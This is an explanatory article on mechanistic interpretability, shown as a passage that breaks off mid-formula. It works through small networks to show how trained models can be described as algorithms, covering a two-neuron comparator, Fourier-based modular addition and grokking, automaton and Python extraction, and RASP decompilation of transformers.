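# Explaining trained neural networks as simplified algorithms

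## What it means to explain a network as an algorithm

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Its makers choose the function's general form and supply examples. During training, an optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody writes down a rule for the task, so a trained network can play Go or continue a sentence without its makers being able to explain how.

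Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain networks as algorithms. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". As elsewhere in computing, an algorithm is a definite series of steps that leads from an input to an output. The usual comparison comes from Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, which likens a network's numbers to a compiled computer program, machine code that runs but that a person can hardly read. Engineers sometimes reverse-engineer such code, working out from the code alone what the program does and how. The goal predates the name, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces part of it to the 1990s, when researchers extracted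 finite-state automata (machines with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them) from small networks.

The comparison with compiled code assumes that a trained network contains a short, readable algorithm to recover. Unlike a compiled program, however, the network never had readable source code. Whether it contains such an algorithm is an empirical question, and researchers disagree about the answer.

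### The parts of a network

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The most important such function here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Without a nonlinear function like this between them, any number of layers of weighted sums would be equivalent to a single layer.

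A neuron's *activation* is the number it produces on a given input. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with the input, much as a program's code stays the same while its variables take new values on each run. When a network chooses among several answers, its last step produces one number, called a *logit*, for each answer. The network's output is the answer with the largest logit.

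Three ways of wiring neurons together come up again and again:

- A *multilayer perceptron* arranges neurons in layers. Each neuron takes the activations of the whole previous layer as its inputs, and the computation runs once from front to back.
- A *recurrent network* takes a sequence one item at a time. It carries a set of activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next, and it applies the same weights at every step.
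- A *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, takes the whole sequence at once and keeps a list of numbers for each position in it. In each layer, an operation known as *attention* computes how relevant every position is to every other and adds to each position a weighted average of information from the rest. A small perceptron then works on each position separately. In the version that *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) describes, this consists of two rounds of weighted sums with a ReLU in between. A transformer layer usually has several attention units working side by side, which researchers call heads.

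### Why researchers train networks on toy tasks

Much of the evidence comes from *toy tasks*, which are small, fully specified problems such as adding hours on a clock face or telling whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. These problems can be solved without a neural network, but they are useful for research because a person can write down the right answer for every input and check a proposed explanation against those answers.

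A twelve-hour clock allows only 144 pairs of hours, so a researcher can determine whether the network and a proposed program agree by comparing their outputs on every pair. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) makes the general point that comparing outputs one by one settles whether two programs compute the same function over a finite set of inputs, but no general procedure can settle this over an infinite set. A language model cannot be checked this way because nobody can run it on all possible texts, and many texts have no agreed right answer to compare with.

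Toy tasks also allow very small networks. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, assembled the *AlgZoo* collection to test interpretability methods. Its networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights, while language models have billions. A drawback of toy tasks is that a researcher who already knows the textbook solution may be too quick to see it in the network. Knowing the right answer for every input doesn't by itself show how the network computes it.

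### A network small enough to work by hand

One of the networks in *AlgZoo* is a recurrent network with two neurons that identifies whether the first or second of two numbers is smaller. It is so small that its whole computation fits in a short table. The group chose its ten weights by hand after analysing a trained network of the same shape. The hand-built network makes no errors, while the trained one errs on roughly one pair in 13,000.

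Call the two neurons A and B. Both start at zero. When a number x arrives, they update together:

- new A = ReLU(x − A + B)
- new B = ReLU(−x + A − B)

The input weights are the +1 and −1 in front of x. The four recurrent weights are the −1 and +1 in the rule for A, and the +1 and −1 in the rule for B. After the network reads the second number, the output weights turn A and B into two logits, A − B for "the first is smaller" and B − A for "the second is smaller".

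| | Input (3, 1) | Input (1, 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the first number | A = ReLU(3) = 3, B = ReLU(−3) = 0 | A = ReLU(1) = 1, B = ReLU(−1) = 0 |
| After the second number | A = ReLU(1 − 3 + 0) = 0, B = ReLU(−1 + 3 − 0) = 2 | A = ReLU(3 − 1 + 0) = 2, B = ReLU(−3 + 1 − 0) = 0 |
| Logits (first, second) | −2, +2 | +2, −2 |
| Output | second | first |

Two correct outputs could be luck, but a little algebra covers every case. Write x₀ for the first number and x₁ for the second. After the first step, A holds x₀ if x₀ is positive, B holds its size if it is negative, and the other neuron is at zero. Either way A − B equals x₀. The second step therefore sets A to ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and B to ReLU(x₀ − x₁). At most one of these is above zero, so A − B now equals x₁ − x₀, and the logits are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁. Leaving ties aside, the network implements this program:

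`return "first" if x₁ − x₀ > 0 else "second"`

### Same outputs, same steps, shorter

To say that the network "runs" this program is to claim that the program gives the same outputs as the network, goes through the same internal steps, and is shorter. All three claims hold for the two-neuron network. The algebra covers every pair of numbers, the difference x₁ − x₀ exists inside the network as A − B, and one subtraction and a comparison replace ten weights and two rounds of updating. People often conflate the three claims, perhaps because all of them are true in cases like this one, but they don't always hold together.

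For whole numbers from 0 to 9, leaving out ties, there are 90 possible inputs, and a lookup table with 90 rows can list the right output for each, matching the network perfectly. But the table doesn't subtract, and it doesn't store the first number while waiting for the second. It is also longer than the hand-built network, at roughly 90 binary choices against 10, since each row holds one of two answers and each weight is either +1 or −1. If the range is extended to 99, the table needs 9,900 rows, while the network and the one-line program stay the same. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) attributes the difference to reuse, because a table stores every output separately, whereas an algorithm stores a rule once (such as carrying in addition) and applies it everywhere.

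Block, a philosopher, argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems can process information differently even if they behave identically and would have done so given any other stimuli. Block's best-known example is a machine that converses by looking up its replies in an impossibly large table. Cognitive scientists call systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent only if they also use the same algorithm on the same functional architecture. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) takes these terms from Zenon Pylyshyn.

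A short program can give the right outputs and still get the network's steps wrong. For example, another way to find the smaller of two whole numbers from 0 to 9 is to count up from zero and return the position of whichever number comes up first. This algorithm is correct, but the two-neuron network doesn't use it. After the second number, the network is in the same state (A = 2, B = 0) on the input (5, 7) as on (1, 3). Its state then holds only the difference between the two numbers, but the counting program needs the numbers themselves.

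A description can also follow the same steps as the network without being short. A printout of the ten weights and the update rule matches the network step for step because it is the network. For a large model, such a printout would contain billions of numbers, and researchers already have them. A description that is merely short is even easier to write. The program "always return first" is shorter than every program above, but it is wrong about half the time.

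In the interpretability literature, "faithful" has been used both for matching a network's outputs and for matching its internal computation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation *behaviourally* faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the network's activations at each layer. The second, stricter sense is the useful one for reverse-engineering, so here a faithful program is one that matches how the network reaches its outputs. A *compact* description is one that is much shorter than the network itself, or much easier to check. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, since a good explanation exploits regularities, but they caution that a shorter description, such as a zip file, isn't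 necessarily easier to understand.

### Ablation and activation patching

To test whether a program follows the network's steps, researchers change something inside the network and see what happens to the output, because comparing outputs can't establish this. They have two standard ways of running this test.

*Ablation* removes a part of the network or fixes its value. The simplest form sets an activation to zero. Suppose we hold neuron B at zero after the second number. On (3, 1) both neurons are then at zero, the logits tie, and the network no longer gives an answer. On (1, 3) nothing changes, because B was already at zero. So B matters when the first number is larger, which fits the algebra. Another form replaces the activation with its average over many inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this slightly more principled, because zero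 usually has no special meaning for a neuron.

*Activation patching* replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input. Suppose we run the two-neuron network on (5, 2) and save the activations after the first number, A = 5 and B = 0. We then run it on (1, 3), but after the first number we overwrite A = 1, B = 0 with the saved pair. The second step gives A = ReLU(3 − 5) = 0 and B = ReLU(−3 + 5) = 2, and the output flips from "first" to "second". If the network stores the first number as A − B, the one-line program predicts this flip, because the stored number is now 5 and the second number, 3, is smaller. The lookup table makes no prediction because it has no intermediate value to swap.

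The main advantage of patching in language models is that the experimenter can choose what to vary. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Ablating an intermediate activation may spoil the answer for many reasons. The activation might carry the landmark, the language of the sentence, or the fact that the sentence is about a location. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. If the output moves towards "Paris", the patched part has something to do with the landmark or with recalling its location. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence would instead show where the model represents the language. Copying activations from a run with the right answer into a run without it tests whether they are enough to restore the answer, and copying the other way tests whether the answer depends on them. Heimersheim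 and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other.

Experiments of this kind show that trained networks with the same outputs can differ internally. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether the number of ones so far in a sequence was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then patched every possible set of hidden units in each network with activations from a different sequence, looking for the smallest set that made the output follow the other sequence more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. No test of the outputs could have revealed this difference. It's a little hard to say how deep the difference goes, because all 30 networks could be flipping a stored bit whenever a one arrives, with the bit spread over more units in some than in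 others. Many people would call that one algorithm.

Researchers who use these tools disagree about what an explanation has to achieve, and about whether most networks have a compact one. Some hold that training often produces short algorithms, and that a patient researcher can read them off the weights and activations, as with addition on a clock face. Others think an explanation should shorten a proof that the network reaches a certain accuracy. The Alignment Research Center, whose programme Paul Christiano restates in *Returning to ARC* (2026), wants explanations that predict a network's behaviour by deduction from its structure, whether or not a person can read them. Still others think many networks contain no short algorithm, only a large collection of partial rules that together get most answers right.

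## The view that networks learn short algorithms

Researchers who think that training often produces short algorithms tend to cite first a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. This is addition on a clock with hours numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how the trained network gets its answers and tested their explanation by deleting parts of the network.

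A programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the result was 113 or more, but the network turns both numbers into angles and adds the angles. So the researchers didn't simply assume that the network used the standard method. Nanda calls the algorithm unexpected in a later comment on Nanda and Lieberum's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), the first write-up of the work.

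The network reads three symbols, a, b and an equals sign, and gives its answer at the position of the equals sign. It has a single layer, with four attention heads followed by a perceptron of 512 ReLU neurons, and more than 200,000 weights. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing. They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step, so that a weight stays large only if it helps reduce the training error.

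### Adding numbers by adding angles

Place the numbers from 0 to p − 1 at equal distances around a circle. The number a then sits at the angle 2πa/p. To use a frequency k, go round the circle k times instead of once, which puts a at the angle 2πka/p. Write w for 2πk/p. The point for a has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), and the algorithm works with these coordinates in four steps:

1. The embedding, a table that holds a list of 128 numbers for each input symbol, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) at a few frequencies. The network doesn't have to calculate any sines, because it needs their values at only 113 points and can store them.
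2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the coordinates of a + b, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights turn the result back by the angle of c: cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c, this step is only a weighted sum.
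4. The network adds up the results for its frequencies. The logit for c is then close to Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), where αₖ is the weight that frequency k gets.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. That happens at every frequency when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of p, so the wrap-around of modular arithmetic needs no separate step.

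Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, so the right answer is 2. At frequency 1 the point for 5 is (−0.22, −0.97) and the point for 4 is (−0.90, −0.43). Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 and a sine of (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97, and (−0.22, 0.97) is the point for 2. Steps 3 and 4, with equal weights, give these scores:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
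| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but the neighbours 1 and 3 come close, at 0.62. All three together give 3 to the right answer and −0.5 to everything else. (Higher frequencies add nothing new, because going round four times in one direction puts the seven numbers where going round three times in the other direction would.)

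With p = 113, a single frequency separates the answers much less well. At frequency 14, an answer off by 8 still scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The trained network used five of the 56 available frequencies.

### Finding the waves in the weights

The first clue came when the researchers plotted a neuron's activation for every pair (a, b) and saw that it was periodic in both numbers, as were the attention weights. In *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda recalls noticing this "weird, circle-y structure" and using the Fourier transform, the usual tool for periodic patterns.

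A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Any list of 113 numbers equals a constant plus some amount of cosine and sine at each frequency from 1 to 56, and the transform gives the amounts. It's an exact change of coordinates, so it can't add a pattern to the weights. In an arbitrary table, all 56 frequencies would show up in similar amounts. In the trained embedding, only six showed up in appreciable amounts, and only five of those (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) mattered much in the rest of the network. Nanda and colleagues call these five the key frequencies.

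They then looked at the weights that lead from the neurons to the logits. If step 3 is right, these weights should be made up of ten patterns, cos(wc) and sin(wc) at each of the five key frequencies. Those patterns reproduce the weights with an error below 0.55% of their size. Each pattern multiplies a weighted sum of the neurons, which the algorithm predicts will be proportional to cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)). The predictions accounted for 93.2% to 98.2% of each sum's variation across inputs. A sum of five cosines, each with a fitted coefficient, accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits.

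The researchers then fitted each neuron separately with a formula made of sines and cosines of a and b at one frequency, together with products of two of them, such as cos(wa)cos(wb). In 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation. The neurons also formed groups by frequency. For instance, the 44 neurons with frequency 14 affected the logits almost entirely through the cosine and sine at that frequency.

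### Deleting frequencies

The researchers replaced or deleted parts of the computation and measured the loss to test whether the network depends on these waves, since good fits alone don't show that it does. Training reduces the loss, which is low when the network puts a high probability on the right answer. Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7, while the intact network had a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

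| Change | Loss afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) parts of the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten output patterns | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Delete only the ten output patterns | 5.27 |

Deleting any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss substantially, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it. In four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, deleting all the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and deleting everything else lowered the loss.

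The improvements (77% in one case) are small in absolute terms, because the intact network already gave the right answer a probability of about 99.99998%. I put more weight on the deletions that made the network worse than guessing, which are hard to explain if the waves are a by-product of some other computation. Still, because the cleaned-up algorithm does better than the network, it isn't an exact copy, and the network must contain some extra activity that slightly gets in the way.

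The four extra networks each used three or four key frequencies, which differed from network to network. Nanda and colleagues also examined 27 networks with more training data, a second layer, a different prime or a different method of discouraging memorisation. They report that all the networks that generalised after training with weight decay used a version of the same algorithm. But the sum of cosines explained between 63.9% and 99.0% of the variation in the logits, depending on the network, and it isn't obvious that 63.9% is enough to call it the same algorithm.

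### Grokking

Many people cared about this network more as an example of grokking than for interpretability. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI had used that term to describe how small networks sometimes learn their training examples quickly, fail on unseen ones for thousands more steps, and then abruptly start getting those right too. The network for addition modulo 113 had memorised its training pairs after about 1,400 passes through the data but didn't get unseen pairs right until about 10,000.

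One natural guess is that the network wanders at random until it stumbles on a general solution. Knowing the algorithm made it possible to check, because the researchers could look for its parts in earlier versions of the network. They defined two *progress measures*:

- *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits. It falls as the algorithm becomes good enough to work without help.
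- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are missing. It rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm for answers that it had previously memorised.

Up to pass 1,400, excluded loss fell along with the training loss, so the network was learning its examples without the key frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses barely moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss started to fall. From 9,400 to 14,000, the test loss suddenly fell. The sum of the squared weights also dropped sharply, which Nanda and colleagues attribute to weight decay removing the memorised answers. The sudden fall in test loss therefore came after the algorithm had formed, when what was left of the memorisation no longer interfered with it.

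This is probably the best argument that the algorithm was worth finding, since the measures revealed something that accuracy alone did not. But both measures use frequencies that the researchers read off the finished network, and the researchers could not use either measure to predict when the jump would come.

Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found the same early structure with a different method. Swaroop trained perceptrons with 256 ReLU neurons to add modulo 97, measured the main frequency and phase (the starting point of the wave) in each neuron's weights, and replaced the weights with ideal waves. When networks had only just learned their training set and their accuracy on unseen pairs was still near zero, their idealised versions got a substantial share of those pairs right. Networks trained with 30% of their labels wrong ended at 0.40% accuracy on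 unseen pairs, while their idealised versions scored 95.8%. Swaroop also ran the procedure on random weights to check that it wasn't producing the correct answers by itself.

Much of the algorithm can therefore be present in weights that don't yet produce right answers. But a program that is right 95.8% of the time and a network that is right 0.40% of the time must agree on fewer than one pair in twenty. So although the program describes something in the network, it would describe the network's behavior very badly.

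Weight decay seems to be a large part of why networks end up with the general solution. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without it or another form of regularisation, meaning a method that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, also find memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation. In the first stage, weight decay and the pressure to reduce the loss act together, and in the second, weight decay dominates. *Why Do You Grok?* adds a theoretical reason for the delay in generalisation. Early in training, a broad class of models can't generalise on modular addition unless they have seen at least a fixed fraction of all possible pairs.

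### How the neurons multiply

The biggest gap in the 2023 account is in step 2. The identities require multiplying cosines and sines, but a ReLU neuron can't multiply its inputs by each other. Nanda and colleagues showed that the right products are present in the neurons' activations, but said much less about how the network computes them.

Attention supplies some of them. A head can multiply, because it scales the information from each position by a number that itself depends on the input. Two of the four heads do this, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52, while the other two only make the embedding's waves larger. That seems to leave the ReLU neurons to produce the products at 14, 41 and 42. The 2022 write-up gives an approximation for a simple case:

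ReLU(0.5 + cos x + cos y) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695 cos x + 0.695 cos y + 0.43 cos x cos y

The last term is a product, so ReLU roughly multiplies. This still doesn't explain why the answer stays correct despite the errors of hundreds of neurons, and Nanda describes the details as "highly convoluted". Nanda also couldn't answer two smaller questions: why one group of neurons was always active, so that ReLU had no effect on it, and why the embedding contained a sixth frequency that the neurons hardly used.

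He and colleagues later gave a fuller explanation for a simpler network, a perceptron without attention that adds modulo 23. As in the transformer, each neuron's weights follow a wave of a single frequency. Their explanation starts from the identity ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. If the neurons' phases are spread evenly, the z/2 terms cancel across the network and the |z|/2 terms remain. The absolute value is symmetric around zero, much like a square, and squaring a sum creates a product because (u + v)² = u² + 2uv + v².

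They tested this by replacing ReLU with other functions in a trained network, without retraining it. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |z|, z² or z⁴, but fell to about 4% with z or z³, which have no symmetric part. Guessing among 23 answers would give roughly the same accuracy. I find this test convincing because it isolates the part of ReLU that matters.

A single neuron gives a poor answer. If the activation is a square, the neuron's contribution to the logit for c contains the useful term cos(w(a+b−c)) and two others that depend on the neuron's phase. Over many neurons with evenly spread phases, the two unwanted terms cancel, which He and colleagues compare to majority voting. A factor that depends on a − b remains, and it raises the scores of 2a and 2b. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, an ideally balanced network of this kind would score 2.5 for the right answer, 0.75 for 3 and 1 (which are 5 + 5 and 4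 + 4), and −1 for the rest, up to a common scale. The right answer still scores highest, though the original algorithm would give it 3 and every other answer −0.5.

That calculation uses squares in place of ReLU. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with cosine weights and random phases gives the right answer with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows. This limit doesn't determine how large the error is with 512 neurons. A further account addresses that error by treating the neurons as sample points in a numerical integral.

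Other details have needed correcting. In Swaroop's perceptrons, the input weights jumped between two levels, like square waves, instead of varying smoothly like cosines. In networks that Swaroop built by hand with 256 ReLU neurons, square input waves gave slightly better accuracy than cosines (98.5% against 97.9%). *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a neuron trained by itself need not settle on a single frequency, so training on this task doesn't always produce the single-frequency pattern.

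The pattern is common in full networks, though. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found single-frequency neurons in perceptrons and transformers of one to four layers, including networks that follow a rival procedure nicknamed Pizza. In networks with trainable embeddings or more than one hidden layer, the number of frequencies grew only with the logarithm of the modulus. This supports the case for a short algorithm, because the table of sums grows much faster, with the square of the modulus.

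### From one network to a general claim

Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) makes the general claim that many people draw from this case, that training a network amounts to a search for simple programs that explain the data. A program here is a solution built from simple pieces that each handle only a few inputs. Furman points out that the training data contained only sums and their answers, not how to compute them. Memorised answers and the trigonometric algorithm both fitted the training pairs almost perfectly, yet training moved the network from memorised answers to the algorithm. Something must have favoured the compact algorithm, though Furman leaves open whether that something should be called "simplicity".

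In this network, the preference for a short algorithm depended partly on conditions the experimenters set. Without regularisation the algorithm never formed, and with only 10% or 20% of the pairs to learn from, the network was still failing on unseen pairs after 40,000 passes. This doesn't refute Furman, since people train most large networks on a great deal of data and with some regularisation, and Nanda and colleagues' network generalised immediately when it had 60% of the pairs.

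The task may also be unusually easy to analyse this way. Adding 1 to a number modulo 113 moves it one place round a circle, so waves are a natural way to represent the problem. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the work to other operations, describes Fourier transforms as "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task". *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) studies other kinds of modular arithmetic and notes that exact analysis is harder there because not every operation has a known formula of this type. The useful progress measures also differ between addition and multiplication.

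Furman accepts that the evidence is consistent with cases like this one being "a strange edge case", and that most networks look far messier, but replies that the mess may come from our tools. Neuroscientists who probed the transistors of an old video-game processor would struggle to find the game's program, even though the chip runs one. Furman suggests that strong weight decay and a single layer similarly made the addition algorithm easy to read, and that other networks may contain programs in a form we can't yet recognise. That's possible, but I think the analogy supports this less than it seems to. We know that the processor runs a program because people wrote it, whereas the dispute is about whether a messy network contains one at all. And if both clean and messy networks are compatible with the claim, it's hard to say what would count against it.

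In the comment on the 2022 write-up, Nanda says more modestly that the main contribution was to prove that mechanistic interpretability is possible, and that people overrate the particular algorithm and the findings about grokking. By December 2025, a team at Google DeepMind had moved away from complete reverse-engineering towards methods that it could test on current models, for reasons Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, calls the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead". Others still pursue it, and *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers keep finding simpler circuits that are also rigorously faithful.

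The addition network is strong evidence that ordinary training can produce a short algorithm nobody planned, and that people can recover most of it and check it by experiment. We can infer very little from it about how often this happens, because the researchers chose a tiny network and a task with an exact mathematical structure. Even so, the analysis took a lot of manual work. Estimating how common such algorithms are would require many networks trained on many different tasks, and a way to extract programs from them without analyzing each one by hand.

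## Recovering program code from trained networks automatically

Researchers have been trying to automate this work since the 1990s, when they extracted finite automata from recurrent networks. An automaton that checks whether a string has an even number of 1s needs two states, "even" and "odd", and switches between them whenever it reads a 1. A network's hidden state can take countless values, but if those values fall into two clusters, and reading a 1 always moves the network from one cluster to the other, the clusters and the moves between them form the same automaton.

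*Representing Formal Languages* (2019) cites a 1996 journal paper on extracting rules from recurrent networks. Some researchers were skeptical, and *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) lists a paper whose title begins "Fool's gold". *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) describes an improved method that proposes an automaton, looks for a string on which the automaton and the network disagree, and uses that string to correct the automaton. For networks that correspond to a small automaton, the extracted automaton generally agreed with the network on over 99% of strings, after seconds or tens of seconds of computing. The method assumes nothing about the network's internal layout, so the 99% measures only how often the outputs match.

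Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, recovered automata for all seven Tomita languages, a standard set of rules about strings of zeros and ones. Extraction worked better on networks that kept training after they stopped making mistakes, because the extra training compressed their hidden states. Extraction is much harder for ordinary language. Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022) report in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages* that exact methods don't scale to it and that scalable methods lose precision.

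### From hidden states to Python

An automaton with thousands of states is not much easier to read than a network. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a step that replaces the table of states with formulas. The method, called MIPS, outputs a Python program.

MIPS first searches for the smallest recurrent network that learns the task perfectly. It then rewrites the weights in a simpler form that computes the same function. Next, it collects the hidden states that occur on the training data and tries to label them with bits or whole numbers. If the states form four clusters, for instance, the clusters may represent the four values of two bits. MIPS tries every way of assigning these values and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Finally, it looks for the simplest formulas that reproduce how the labels change from step to step.

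For a network trained to add binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters. With clearer variable names, the central two lines of the extracted program are:

```
out   = carry ^ c ^ d
carry = (carry + c + d) > 1     # using the old carry
```

Here c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, and the symbol ^ gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 11 and 01 (three and one), the code starts with the rightmost digits, 1 and 1, which give an output of 0 and a carry of 1. The next digits, 1 and 0, with that carry, also give 0 and carry 1, and the last carry becomes the first digit of the answer, 100 (four). Children learn this method for decimal addition, and nobody had put it in the training data. Michaud and colleagues also used a program verifier to prove that the code adds binary numbers of any length correctly. The proof doesn't cover the network, whose weights only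 approximate those two lines of code.

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks in its benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model prompted to write code from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, but missed 13 that MIPS solved. That model dates from January 2024, so the comparison matters less now than MIPS's own success rate. The researchers kept only tasks that their networks had learned perfectly, so every task had a working network, but MIPS could not turn about half of these networks into correct code.

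MIPS failed on some networks because their hidden states were too noisy for it to assign whole numbers without mistakes. Others, such as those that tracked which of several numbers had occurred most often, stored quantities on a continuous scale, which MIPS doesn't search for. It solved running sums modulo 3 but failed on modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The transformer that adds modulo 113 arranges its numbers in circles, which MIPS would have trouble recognising because it searches for bits and integer grids, but it isn't clear that this is why it failed on those modular sums.

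The rewriting step also matters, because even a short program can be hard to understand. One network had learned to add up the last five numbers in a list. Without rewriting, its extracted program was short but full of constants such as 198, −11 and 483. With rewriting, it was a short program that kept the last five numbers in five variables and added them.

### A programming language shaped like a transformer

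Transformers don't carry a single state from step to step, so an automaton is an awkward way to describe one. In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav proposed a programming language called RASP whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the sequence, and there are three basic operations:

- `select` compares positions in pairs and marks, for each position, which others to read from.
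- `aggregate` averages a variable over the marked positions.
- An elementwise operation calculates something at every position separately.

`select` and `aggregate` together correspond to an attention head, and the third operation corresponds to the small perceptron that follows it. Suppose the sequence is "o b r o" and, for each position, `select` marks the one immediately before it. Applying `aggregate` to the letters then gives "o" at the second position, "b" at the third and "r" at the fourth. A later operation can use these preceding letters.

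RASP doesn't match real attention exactly. Bau Lab's *Thinking Like Transformers* points out that a RASP selector contains only yes and no values, while an attention head spreads continuous weights that sum to 1. Still, the original experiments gave some reason to take RASP seriously. According to Bau Lab's *RASP*, transformers trained on tasks such as sorting and reversing a sequence generally needed about as many heads and layers as the RASP program for the task. This is evidence about how many heads and layers a task needs, but it doesn't establish that the trained network uses them as the program would.

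Converting a program into a network is fairly easy. As *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* explains, the tool Tracr compiles a RASP program into transformer weights that do the same thing. Interpretability researchers use these networks for testing because they know the right explanation in advance. The networks are somewhat artificial, though. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that compiled transformers use only all-or-nothing attention and often have more layers than they need. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) trains a second network to turn compiled weights back into RASP code. But somebody deliberately put the program into a compiled network, so recovering it can't show whether ordinary training produces programs.

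Another approach is to constrain the network before training. *Learning Transformer Programs* uses a modified transformer in which each attention head reads a fixed set of variables, applies a learned rule and writes the result to its own address. The trained network converts automatically into discrete code that a person can read. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) instead let the network learn its own instruction set, but another neural network has to carry out the instructions. Such work shows that training can find a program when the design allows little else, but a standard transformer is not restricted in this way.

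### Translating a trained transformer exactly

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small, standard transformers in the style of GPT-2, with one to four layers. They translated these models into D-RASP, a dialect of RASP that uses continuous attention weights like those of a real transformer. The translation is exact under one condition.

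The translation can go ahead if layer normalization can be made linear with little change to the network's behaviour. At several points in a transformer, layer normalization takes the list of numbers at a position, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on the whole list, so the effect of one contribution depends on all the others. Huang and colleagues make the step linear by replacing the standard deviation with a fixed number.

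To see why linearity helps, take the first layer. The network represents the symbol at position i by adding two lists of numbers, one for which symbol it is and one for where it stands. Write this as E·tᵢ + P·pᵢ, where tᵢ and pᵢ contain a single 1 that picks out the right column of the tables E and P. An attention head scores how much position i should read from position j by the formula

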